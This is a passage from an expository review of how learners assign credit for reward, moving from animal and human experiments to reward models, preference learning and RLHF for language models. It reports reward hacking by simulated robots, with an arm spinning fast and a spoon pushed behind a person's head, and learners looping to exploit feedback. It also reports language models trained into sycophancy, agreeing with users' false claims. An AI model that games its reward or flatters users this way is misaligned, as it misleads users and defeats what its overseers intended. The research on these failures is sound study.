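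Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, tested six macaques. Three had surgery to remove part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. In each session of 300 trials, the monkeys chose repeatedly among three new pictures, each with its own changing chance of reward. Halfway through, a different picture became the best choice.

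After surgery, the three monkeys still found the best picture in the first half and followed changes in its value, but they failed to settle on the new best picture in the second half. They changed their choice 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before surgery, which doesn't fit the usual explanation for such failures, that the animal can't give up its old choice.

After a monkey had picked A several times and then tried B, a reward for B made a healthy monkey more likely to pick B again, but made an operated monkey more likely to go back to A. This effect grew with the number of earlier A choices. Credit also spread forwards in time, so a reward for A made the operated monkeys more likely to stay with B if they chose it afterwards. A reward for A or B still made them less likely to pick C, so they had not simply become confused about the pictures.

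A rule that gives less credit to earlier choices, such as the λ rule in temporal-difference learning, can produce the first of these mistakes. Suppose each choice gets 80% as much credit as the one after it. If a monkey picks A four times and then B, and B earns a reward of 1, B gets a credit of 1 while the four A choices get a total of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 ≈ 2.36. The rule does no harm while the monkey keeps making the same choice, because that choice gets the credit whichever trial it lands on. This explains why the operated monkeys did well until the best picture changed.

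The healthy monkeys also gave neighbouring choices a little credit for a reward, but their more precise learning outweighed this tendency. Walton and colleagues conclude that the operation exposed a cruder way of learning that all the animals already had.

The evidence for two ways of learning is stronger than the evidence about where the precise one is located in the brain. Only three animals were operated on, and *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage* reports that removing this tissue by suction impairs such learning, while killing the same cells with a toxin does not. The suction may have impaired learning partly by cutting nerve fibres that pass nearby. A review, *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, places the critical region further to the side, where disruption by ultrasound also leads monkeys to credit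 the wrong choices.

Uninjured people show both kinds of learning. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues, 2016), 30 people watched a stream of shapes, one at a time, and could pay a small cost to select any of them. A successful choice earned a reward exactly three seconds later, often after the person had made another choice. Other rewards, in a different colour, arrived at random, and the participants knew these were unrelated to their choices.

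The participants mostly credited the choice they had made three seconds earlier, but not exclusively:

- A reward made them more likely to repeat a choice from the previous second and a half, which could not have caused it.
- If they had often picked one shape in the last 30 trials, it received some of the credit for rewards that other shapes had earned.
- They selected more shapes of every kind when random rewards were frequent.

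In a second experiment, Jocham and colleagues changed only the instructions. They told participants in some rounds that each reward came from the current choice, in others from the choice one or two trials before, and in others from some recent choice. The delay was actually always random. Participants credited whichever choice the instructions pointed to, so what they learned from a reward depended on what they believed had caused it. With standard training algorithms, by contrast, a sentence in the prompt about where the reward comes from may change what a language model does, but it doesn't change how the algorithm divides the reward.

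### Deciding whether someone else caused the outcome

The participants in Jocham's experiments had to decide which of their own choices to credit. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) examined what people do when something other than their choice may have caused the outcome. In two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, people imagined mining for gold and chose repeatedly between two mines, and each choice produced gold or worthless rocks. In some territories a bandit occasionally stole the gold and left rocks, and in others a tycoon occasionally left extra gold. The participants knew which character was present, but not when it had intervened.

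Rocks in the bandit's territory say less about the mine than gold does, because only the mine can produce gold there. The model that Dorfman and colleagues fitted to people's choices expresses this with one extra factor:

new estimate = old estimate + α × ψ × (reward − old estimate)

The reward is 1 for gold and 0 for rocks, α is the learning rate, and ψ is the probability that the outcome came from the mine. Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), repeated the task with a better mine that produced gold 70% of the time, a worse one that produced it 30% of the time, and a character who intervened on 30% of trials. For rocks from the better mine in the bandit's territory, Bayes' rule gives

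ψ = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.41

The table gives ψ for every case, assuming the person already knows how good the mine is. In practice, the person has to use the current estimate.

| Territory | Outcome | ψ, better mine | ψ, worse mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Gold | 1 | 1 |
| Bandit | Rocks | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Tycoon | Gold | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Tycoon | Rocks | 1 | 1 |

The factor ψ corrects for the bandit exactly. In the bandit's territory, the better mine yields gold on only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of trials, so a learner that ignored the bandit would settle on an estimate of 0.49. With ψ included, an estimate of 0.7 stays the same on average, because 49% of outcomes raise it in proportion to 0.3, 51% lower it in proportion to 0.41 × 0.7, and the two effects cancel.

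A learner that ignored the bandit and the tycoon would still choose correctly between two mines in the same territory, since each character affects both mines equally. But it would go wrong when comparing mines from different territories. The worse mine in the tycoon's territory yields gold on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of trials, so it would look slightly better than the better mine in the bandit's territory.

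People behaved roughly as the model predicts. They learned less from bad outcomes when a bandit was present and less from good ones when a tycoon was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, this happened whether or not they knew how often the character intervened, and they still learned something from outcomes they attributed to it. In the 2021 study, 31 people made 120 choices each and guessed after every outcome whether the character had caused it. Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues estimated an 82% probability that the most common way of learning was a version of the model based on each person's own guesses, and a 17% probability that it was a version using the true intervention rate of 30%. The probability was 0.1% for a rival model with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes in each territory but no reasoning about causes.

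These results depended on what the researchers had told the participants. Finding gold on 49% of trials is equally consistent with a good mine with a bandit and a mediocre mine without one, just as the 90% approval rate in the earlier example was consistent with chatbots of very different accuracy.

People can also identify the likely hidden cause of an outcome without using that judgement when they learn from it. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning strengthens with age*, gave a similar task to 90 people aged 7 to 25. Participants of all ages tended to attribute rocks to the robber and gold to the millionaire. The choices of adolescents and adults fitted models that used these judgements, but those of children aged 7 to 12 best fitted the simplest model, which had one learning rate and treated every outcome as though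 the mine had caused it.

Similarly, a language model in ordinary reinforcement learning may be able to recognise that a grader has made a mistake, but the algorithm that updates it uses the full reward unless its developers have built in a correction like ψ.

### People who give the rewards

The reverse problem arises when a person trains a machine, which then has to interpret the person's feedback. People need time to react, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it had chosen between 6 and 24 more actions by the time the trainer pressed a button.

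TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It deals with the delay by spreading each piece of feedback over the recent past. In the version that MacGlashan and colleagues tested, every moment between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the button press is equally likely to be the one the trainer meant. The window is 0.6 seconds long, so each action in it gets

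0.033 / 0.6 = 0.055

of the feedback, and about 18 actions share it. Suppose the robot turned towards a ball for 0.2 seconds of that window and drove forwards for the other 0.4, and the trainer pressed +1 because of the turn. Turning gets a third of the credit and driving gets two thirds. More feedback will sort this out only if the robot sometimes turns without driving or drives without turning.

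MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, lets the trainer indicate how far back the credit should go by choosing the feedback value. It skips the last six actions, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for reaction time. Feedback of +1 or −1 then fades by 5% for each earlier action, so its effect halves roughly every 0.45 seconds. Feedback of +4 credits a much longer stretch of behaviour. It fades by only 0.01% per action, so an action from a minute earlier still gets 83% of the full effect.

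Delay matters less for chatbots, because each rating applies to a particular answer. But the rating usually covers the whole answer, and most raters cannot indicate which part they meant.

### Feedback that depends on what the learner used to do

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation should get the same feedback whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds it either cut through the green squares ("bad"), took a long way round ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the long way round. The table shows how people rated the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 for severe punishment to +50 for the greatest reward.

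| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised it for a step, while the others punished it for the same step in the same place. These ratings would contradict each other if a learner treated them as facts about the step.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy usually does. If a dog can take three routes worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of +5 for a dog that always takes the worst route and −5 for a dog that always takes the best. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage when it updates the policy.

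The ratings only partly support this. A dog that has always taken the middle route does no better or worse by taking it again, so the advantage of that action is 0, yet people punished that dog at least as severely as the one that had got worse. They may have been punishing its failure to improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to the video game Minecraft, describes human feedback as "an unbiased estimate of the advantage function", which is a stronger claim than the dog experiment supports.

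Even so, the difference between the two interpretations had practical consequences when MacGlashan and colleagues trained a real robot. They first used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid button presses, and to drive forwards when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove off. Suppose that, after the early presses, TAMER's estimates of the feedback were 10 for staying and 5 for driving. A single press of +1 lowers the estimate for staying, and once that falls below 5, the robot drives. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback makes it more likely to repeat the action.

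With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH would use the feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would work for an ordinary user.

### Reward as a message

Mark Ho and colleagues reported in 2019 that people use reward mainly to communicate what they want the learner to do. Trainers expect the learner to interpret reward that way, rather than try to maximise the total.

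Suppose the goal is five steps away, and a trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back. This feedback makes the right direction clear, but a learner that maximises reward can exploit it by repeatedly stepping forwards and back, gaining 0.5 each time. After 11 rounds it has 5.5 points, more than the 5 it would get by walking straight to the goal, and it can continue indefinitely. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier research often found such cycles when learners treated human feedback as a reward to maximise. A trainer can prevent this by making the penalty for a step back equal to the reward for a step forwards, so that the rewards around any loop cancel, but few trainers would think to check this.

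In RLHF, raters give feedback as a message about the model's behaviour, and the model is then trained to maximise that feedback. A model that learns to seek approval for its own sake may flatter the rater, a failure known as sycophancy. The dog experiment suggests that raters who get used to better answers may also start to give the same answer lower marks. Asking raters to compare two answers partly protects against this. Suppose a rater judges two answers to be worth 7 and 5, and scores each by how far it exceeds what the rater has come to expect. If the rater expects 4, the scores are +3 and +1. If the rater later expects 6, they are +1 and −1. The better answer scores 2 higher in both cases, but a system that collected separate ratings would record the second answer as good at first and bad later.

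## Reward models that learn the wrong reason for a preference

Asking raters to compare two answers cancels out changes in their standards, but it doesn't show why they preferred the one they chose. They may have chosen it because it was correct, longer, or more neatly laid out. A reward model has to infer the reason from many such choices, and it can predict nearly all of them correctly while being wrong about why the raters made them.

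### Two features that always occur together

Developers usually fit reward models with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It has the same form as the Boltzmann model of raters, with β set to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives to answer A. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.13 if P was 0.88 and 2.13 if P was 0.12.

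Suppose a very simple reward model looks at only two features of an answer:

score = w₁ × (1 if correct) + w₂ × (1 if long)

Suppose also that in the training data every correct answer is long and every wrong answer is short, and that raters pick the correct one 88% of the time. The two scores in each comparison then differ by w₁ + w₂. Since σ(2) = 0.88, any weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly.

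| Weights (correct, long) | Chance that a long correct answer beats a short wrong one | Chance that a short correct answer beats a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A million more comparisons of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum but no information about how to divide it. Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't help either, because all three versions get the same score. A single comparison between a short correct answer and a long wrong one would provide evidence about the division. If the rater picks the correct answer, the odds in favour of the first set of weights over the last rise by a factor of 0.88 / 0.12 ≈ 7.4.

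When the data don't determine how to divide the 2 points between length and correctness, the training procedure does. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent increases them equally and ends at (1, 1). But if the network receives length as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, length ends up contributing 1.8 points and correctness only 0.2. The short correct answer then has only a 17% chance of beating the long wrong one. Something similar probably happens in large networks, which can detect length far more easily than correctness.

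### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this problem. In it, *reward misidentification* means a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but produces bad behaviour when a policy maximises it.

Their three main tasks used simulated robots. One robot had to move the tip of a jointed arm to a target, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and the third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a true reward written in code, so the researchers could generate preferences automatically and check the resulting behaviour. For each task they recorded 324 runs, from expert to completely random, and compared all 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained a policy on its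 scores for a million steps. The reward model's input included all the information needed to calculate the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy can also fail because training didn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. To rule this out, the researchers used the learned reward to score the policy that failed and the one that succeeded. In the reaching task, the average scores were 45.0 for the failed policy and 3.4 for the successful one. The scores were 277 and 124 for feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 for scratching. Training had therefore worked, but the learned reward rated the resulting behaviour above success. For a simulated running robot, however,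 the reward model fitted to the full data gave the better policy the higher score, so the researchers blamed the optimisation.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training runs, fast-moving joints were slightly more common when the true reward was high, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions for ordinary runs, and the model correctly ranked runs in which the arm only folded below runs in which it reached the target. But the policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in the training runs, until speed outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

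The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. Almost all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, where moving backwards also brings the spoon closer to the mouth. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the mouth in centimetres, so a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth gets −10 and a spoon at the mouth gets 0. A reward that counts only backward movement can give the same two scores, but it gives +10 to a spoon 10 cm past the mouth, where the true reward is −10. The true reward did depend on the spoon's position, but the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between them.

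Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Distractor features.** The reaching robot did much better when the reward model could no longer see joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. Its performance fell almost in a straight line as the researchers put these features back. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its misleading feature was one that the reward model needed.
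- **Noise.** In one version, the simulated rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
- **Hidden causes.** When the reward model couldn't see the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time instead of 97%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either. The missing information was unnecessary for feeding someone but essential for inferring what the rater wanted.

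The hidden food reverses the problem of an evaluator with a partial view, since here the learner saw less than the evaluator did.

Several obvious remedies had limited success. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% for feeding, but only from 4% to 10% for reaching and from 0% to 1% for scratching. Larger reward models did not reliably help. A penalty for straying from the training data worsened the results, because the policy learned to exploit the network that estimated how far it had strayed. The researchers also repeatedly added comparisons of the latest policy's runs and continued training, for 50 rounds. Such runs should expose a spinning arm, but the policies still performed poorly. The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary and don't explain the result.

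Test accuracy can be just as misleading for language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models for mathematics. A standard model picked the better solution 67.9% of the time, and a rival called InfoRM 66.1%. The policy trained on the standard model solved 67.8% of the test problems, while the one trained on InfoRM solved 48.0%, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

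### Letting the evaluator decide what matters

The two-feature example suggests fixing the problem by collecting or creating comparisons that separate the features. Someone or something must still decide which features should count towards the reward, and the methods proposed since 2022 differ mainly in who or what decides.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) leave the decision to the evaluator and have an algorithm choose the questions. In one of their test tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the recorded runs go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success just as well as reaching the goal does. A reward model may then learn to reward standing still anywhere.

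Their reward model keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and the algorithm requests a ranking for whichever run should narrow that range the most. In the two-feature example, suppose (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally likely. Comparing another long correct answer with a short wrong one provides no information about which set of weights is right, since both make the same prediction, but comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one provides about 0.47 bits on average.

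The algorithm then finds the run's place in a ranked list by repeatedly halving the list. If 63 runs are already ranked, about six questions are enough to infer how the new run compares with all of them. But one mistaken answer can put the run in the wrong place and create many false comparisons.

With this method, the average return on the water task was 18.1, compared with 12.9 for ordinary preference learning. On a version with lava to avoid, it was 17.7, compared with 8.7. The difference depended mostly on how often each method's reward model learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues ran each method only five times per task and acknowledge that the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. The algorithm can also choose only among existing runs. If every recorded run stops only at the goal, no question about those runs can distinguish the goal from the still water.

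Evaluators can also explain their choices. A 2024 forerunner of this approach, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, gives the example of someone who prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, which suggests that its weight doesn't matter to them. That method needs a list of features in advance, whereas *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written in ordinary language.

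In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. Every preference came with the reason that the cube was larger. A language model with fixed parameters turns this reason into a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a trainable encoder maps each run of the robot to a point in the same space. The method splits each point into a part along the reason's direction and a part perpendicular to it. In two dimensions, if the reason points along the first axis, a run at (3, 2) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 2). Training requires the part along the reason to predict the preference, and it pushes the perpendicular part to contribute equally to the scores of the two runs being compared.

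A reason isn't enough by itself, because the encoder could still learn to place red cubes further along the "larger" direction. But the researchers also trained the model on a second task with the same reason, where the larger cube was always blue, so colour alone could not explain the preferences in both tasks.

After the researchers swapped the colours in the picking task, the model trained with reasons was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. When the models worked from camera images, the figures were 71% and 17%. Without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was still right 78% of the time. But with four training tasks, the model with reasons did worse on a pulling task, where it was right 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the model without them.

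A computer generated all of these reasons, and Hwang and colleagues note that real ones may be unreliable or expensive to collect. Raters may also not know their own reasons. A rater who favours long answers without noticing might write that the longer answer was more accurate, and the reward model could then learn to treat length as a sign of accuracy.

### Letting a language model or the data decide

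*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse, which produces new comparisons in which the better answer is known.

These rewrites often change other things too. A clearer explanation, for example, may also be longer. The researchers therefore take the same two answers, pair them with an unrelated question and label the result a tie. Two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless to someone who asked about income tax, but one is still longer than the other. A reward model that learns to score them equally has to stop rewarding length for its own sake. For ties, the penalty is

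−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this method raised one model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, and its accuracy on safety questions by nearly ten points. It also beat an earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, though its training did not include them. It was less consistent on a set of difficult chat comparisons, where it did worse than the earlier method in three of six set-ups.

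Srivastava and colleagues also prove that the method approximately recovers the true weights, but only if each rewrite changes exactly one attribute and the irrelevant features aren't consequences of the relevant ones. The clear but longer explanation violates both conditions. The reward model also inherits the language model's criteria for quality, including any omissions. The ties could cause problems too, because they teach the reward model to ignore qualities that people value whatever the question is, such as politeness.

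Yang and colleagues' method, which doesn't require anyone to name the features, divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only the "causal" part. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the other part, while training also alters the representation to make that predictor fail. Anything that helps predict preferences therefore tends to move into the causal part. A further penalty limits how much information that part can hold, and another component checks that the two parts together still describe the whole answer.

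What the method treats as causal therefore depends on the preference data. In the two-feature example, length predicts preferences exactly as well as correctness does, so the method cannot identify length as the spurious feature.

The method did work when the irrelevant feature predicted the preference less reliably. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, only the preferred answer had the phrase in 64% of pairs, only the rejected answer had it in 4%, and both or neither had it in the remaining 32%. The training data therefore contained plenty of evidence that something else mattered. When they added the phrase at random to the test answers, a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while theirs was only 1.7 points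 less accurate. Policies trained with their reward model solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with the standard one.

A related method trains a reward model to ignore whatever distinguishes two sets of text, so the choice of text determines what it ignores. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on English preferences while making its internal representations of English and translated text as similar as possible. This improved average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese text from 62.1% to 66.1%. The method is appropriate when the sets differ only in language, but if one set also contained better answers, the reward model could learn to ignore some of what makes them better.

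### Auditing a reward model

Developers can test a finished reward model by changing one attribute of an answer and checking whether the score changes. They can more easily compare existing answers that have the attribute with others that lack it, but this can mislead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment would appear to favour positive texts.

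A language model can rewrite each text with the opposite sentiment, but it tends to correct typos as well. Reber and colleagues therefore have it rewrite the text twice, once to change the sentiment and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites contain the same incidental corrections, so these should cancel out.

They tested this with whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows the scores for one review.

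| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Starting with a vowel appears to lower the reward by 2 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added.

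The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change, and that they affect the score independently of the attribute under test. The first assumption is more plausible for typos than for length, because a rewriter usually has to add some content to make an answer longer.

Double rewriting casts doubt on some of the evidence for length bias, the tendency of reward models to score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than simple comparisons had suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may come mainly from how people measured it. One of the models was designed to correct faults in another, including length bias. It had improved less than it first appeared to, and may have begun to penalise complex answers instead.

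Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with problems with sycophancy and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer was in the style of a particular language model. These results are compatible with Reber and colleagues', since length can affect scores less than people thought and still affect them.

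The direction of the bias can vary too. In the mathematics tests by Yang and colleagues, the older reward models gave *lower* scores to longer solutions, while the scores from their own model hardly changed with length. But they compared different solutions rather than longer and shorter versions of the same one. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, so this is weaker evidence of how length itself affects the score.

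Once an audit has found a bias, developers may be able to remove it without retraining the whole reward model. Fein and colleagues make a simple linear adjustment inside the model, which needs little labelled data but works only for some biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a score. It covers seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes how to correct for five features of style, such as the number of characters and paragraphs, when the reward model is in use.

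All of these methods require someone to suspect the bias first. Developers would be unlikely to suspect a bias toward words for creatures, which occurred in a deployed chatbot. The system in *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by learning to propose explanations for a reward model's choices. It tests each explanation on altered answers and keeps those that the tests support and that conflict with human preferences. Developers can then use these explanations to create corrective training data.

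An audit that finds only a small effect doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training. Reber and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a policy trained on that model. The gap can be large, as with the spinning robot arm, where speed had little effect on the scores of ordinary runs.

### Describing what raters preferred

Developers can also look for unwanted preferences in the data before they train a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text with a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They then select the features that best predict which answer raters chose. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier account of the method, found that five to ten concepts, including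 having several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the predictable preference in six datasets.

The method also distinguishes what raters preferred from what a dataset can show about their preferences. For example, if the two answers in each pair are always equally funny, it is impossible to tell from any number of comparisons whether raters like jokes.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to compress preference data into a short list of written principles. People can inspect the principles for bias, and an AI annotator can apply them to check how well they explain the choices in the data. The reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calculates its score directly from interpretable features. One feature responds to mathematical and technical reasoning, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

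These descriptions rely on correlations, so they can't separate two features that always occur together any better than a reward model can. If correct answers usually have headers, an apparent preference for headers may be a preference for correctness. Rewriting answers with and without headers and asking raters to choose again would help show which feature they prefer. The data also may not explain everything about a reward model. Some biases come from the language model that developers started with, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indicates.

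Sometimes the reward model has learned the right reason for a preference, but the developers don't like that reason. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A reward model that penalised refusals would accurately reflect these voters' preferences. The researchers reversed this kind of preference by relabelling the harmful examples, which replaced the voters' judgement about what should count with their own. This improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

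## Language models trained on rewards with more than one explanation

A language model can earn the same reward by being accurate, by agreeing with the user or by guessing well. What it learns from the reward also depends on its habits from earlier training and on how the prompt describes the task. Researchers have trained models on rewards that several behaviours could earn, then tested which behaviour the models learned.

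### Agreement with the user

Raters often prefer an answer that agrees with the user, and this preference is often justified because the user is right. Rewarding an answer that agrees with a correct user could teach a model either to be accurate or to agree with users. Only cases where the user is wrong can distinguish the two.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data to test whether raters favoured answers that agreed with the user. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The researchers also tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored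 a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure probably overstates how strongly the reward model favours agreement. The sycophantic answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the answers differed in persuasiveness as well as agreement.

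In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reexamined the preference data, separating cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable answer was preferred. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

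| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters in two of the datasets mostly favoured agreement when it was justified. Voters on Chatbot Arena also favoured it strongly when users were wrong about moral or personal matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of justified agreement can mislead a model, because the model may learn that agreement in general brings reward. They did not train models on these comparisons to test this.

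### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what a policy does with a reward that slightly favours agreement. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training reweights the original model's answers:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

The number k measures how strongly training favours reward over keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction, training raises the rate of agreement to 40% with k at 1 and 65% with k at 2. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% and 6.9%. Training can amplify only what the model already does, so a model that almost always corrects false claims before training has some protection.

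The average reward also does not always predict which behaviour training will increase. For example, corrections might always score 0.5, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.3. Weak training (k = 0.1) then reduces agreement from 20% to 19.8%, but strong training (k = 2) raises it to 79%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers that score 3.

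Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that contained a mistake, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the rest, so training on a single reward model can have opposite effects on different questions.

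They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Applying the penalty requires knowing when the user is wrong, information the original reward lacked.

They conjecture that the raters are biased because people who write a prompt and then judge the answers may share the misconception in the prompt, and so reward answers that agree with them. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this explanation, since its voters judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

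### Sycophancy that no rater asked for

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three open models saved after each stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training.

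Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' models, which had also been trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues could not trace that influence.

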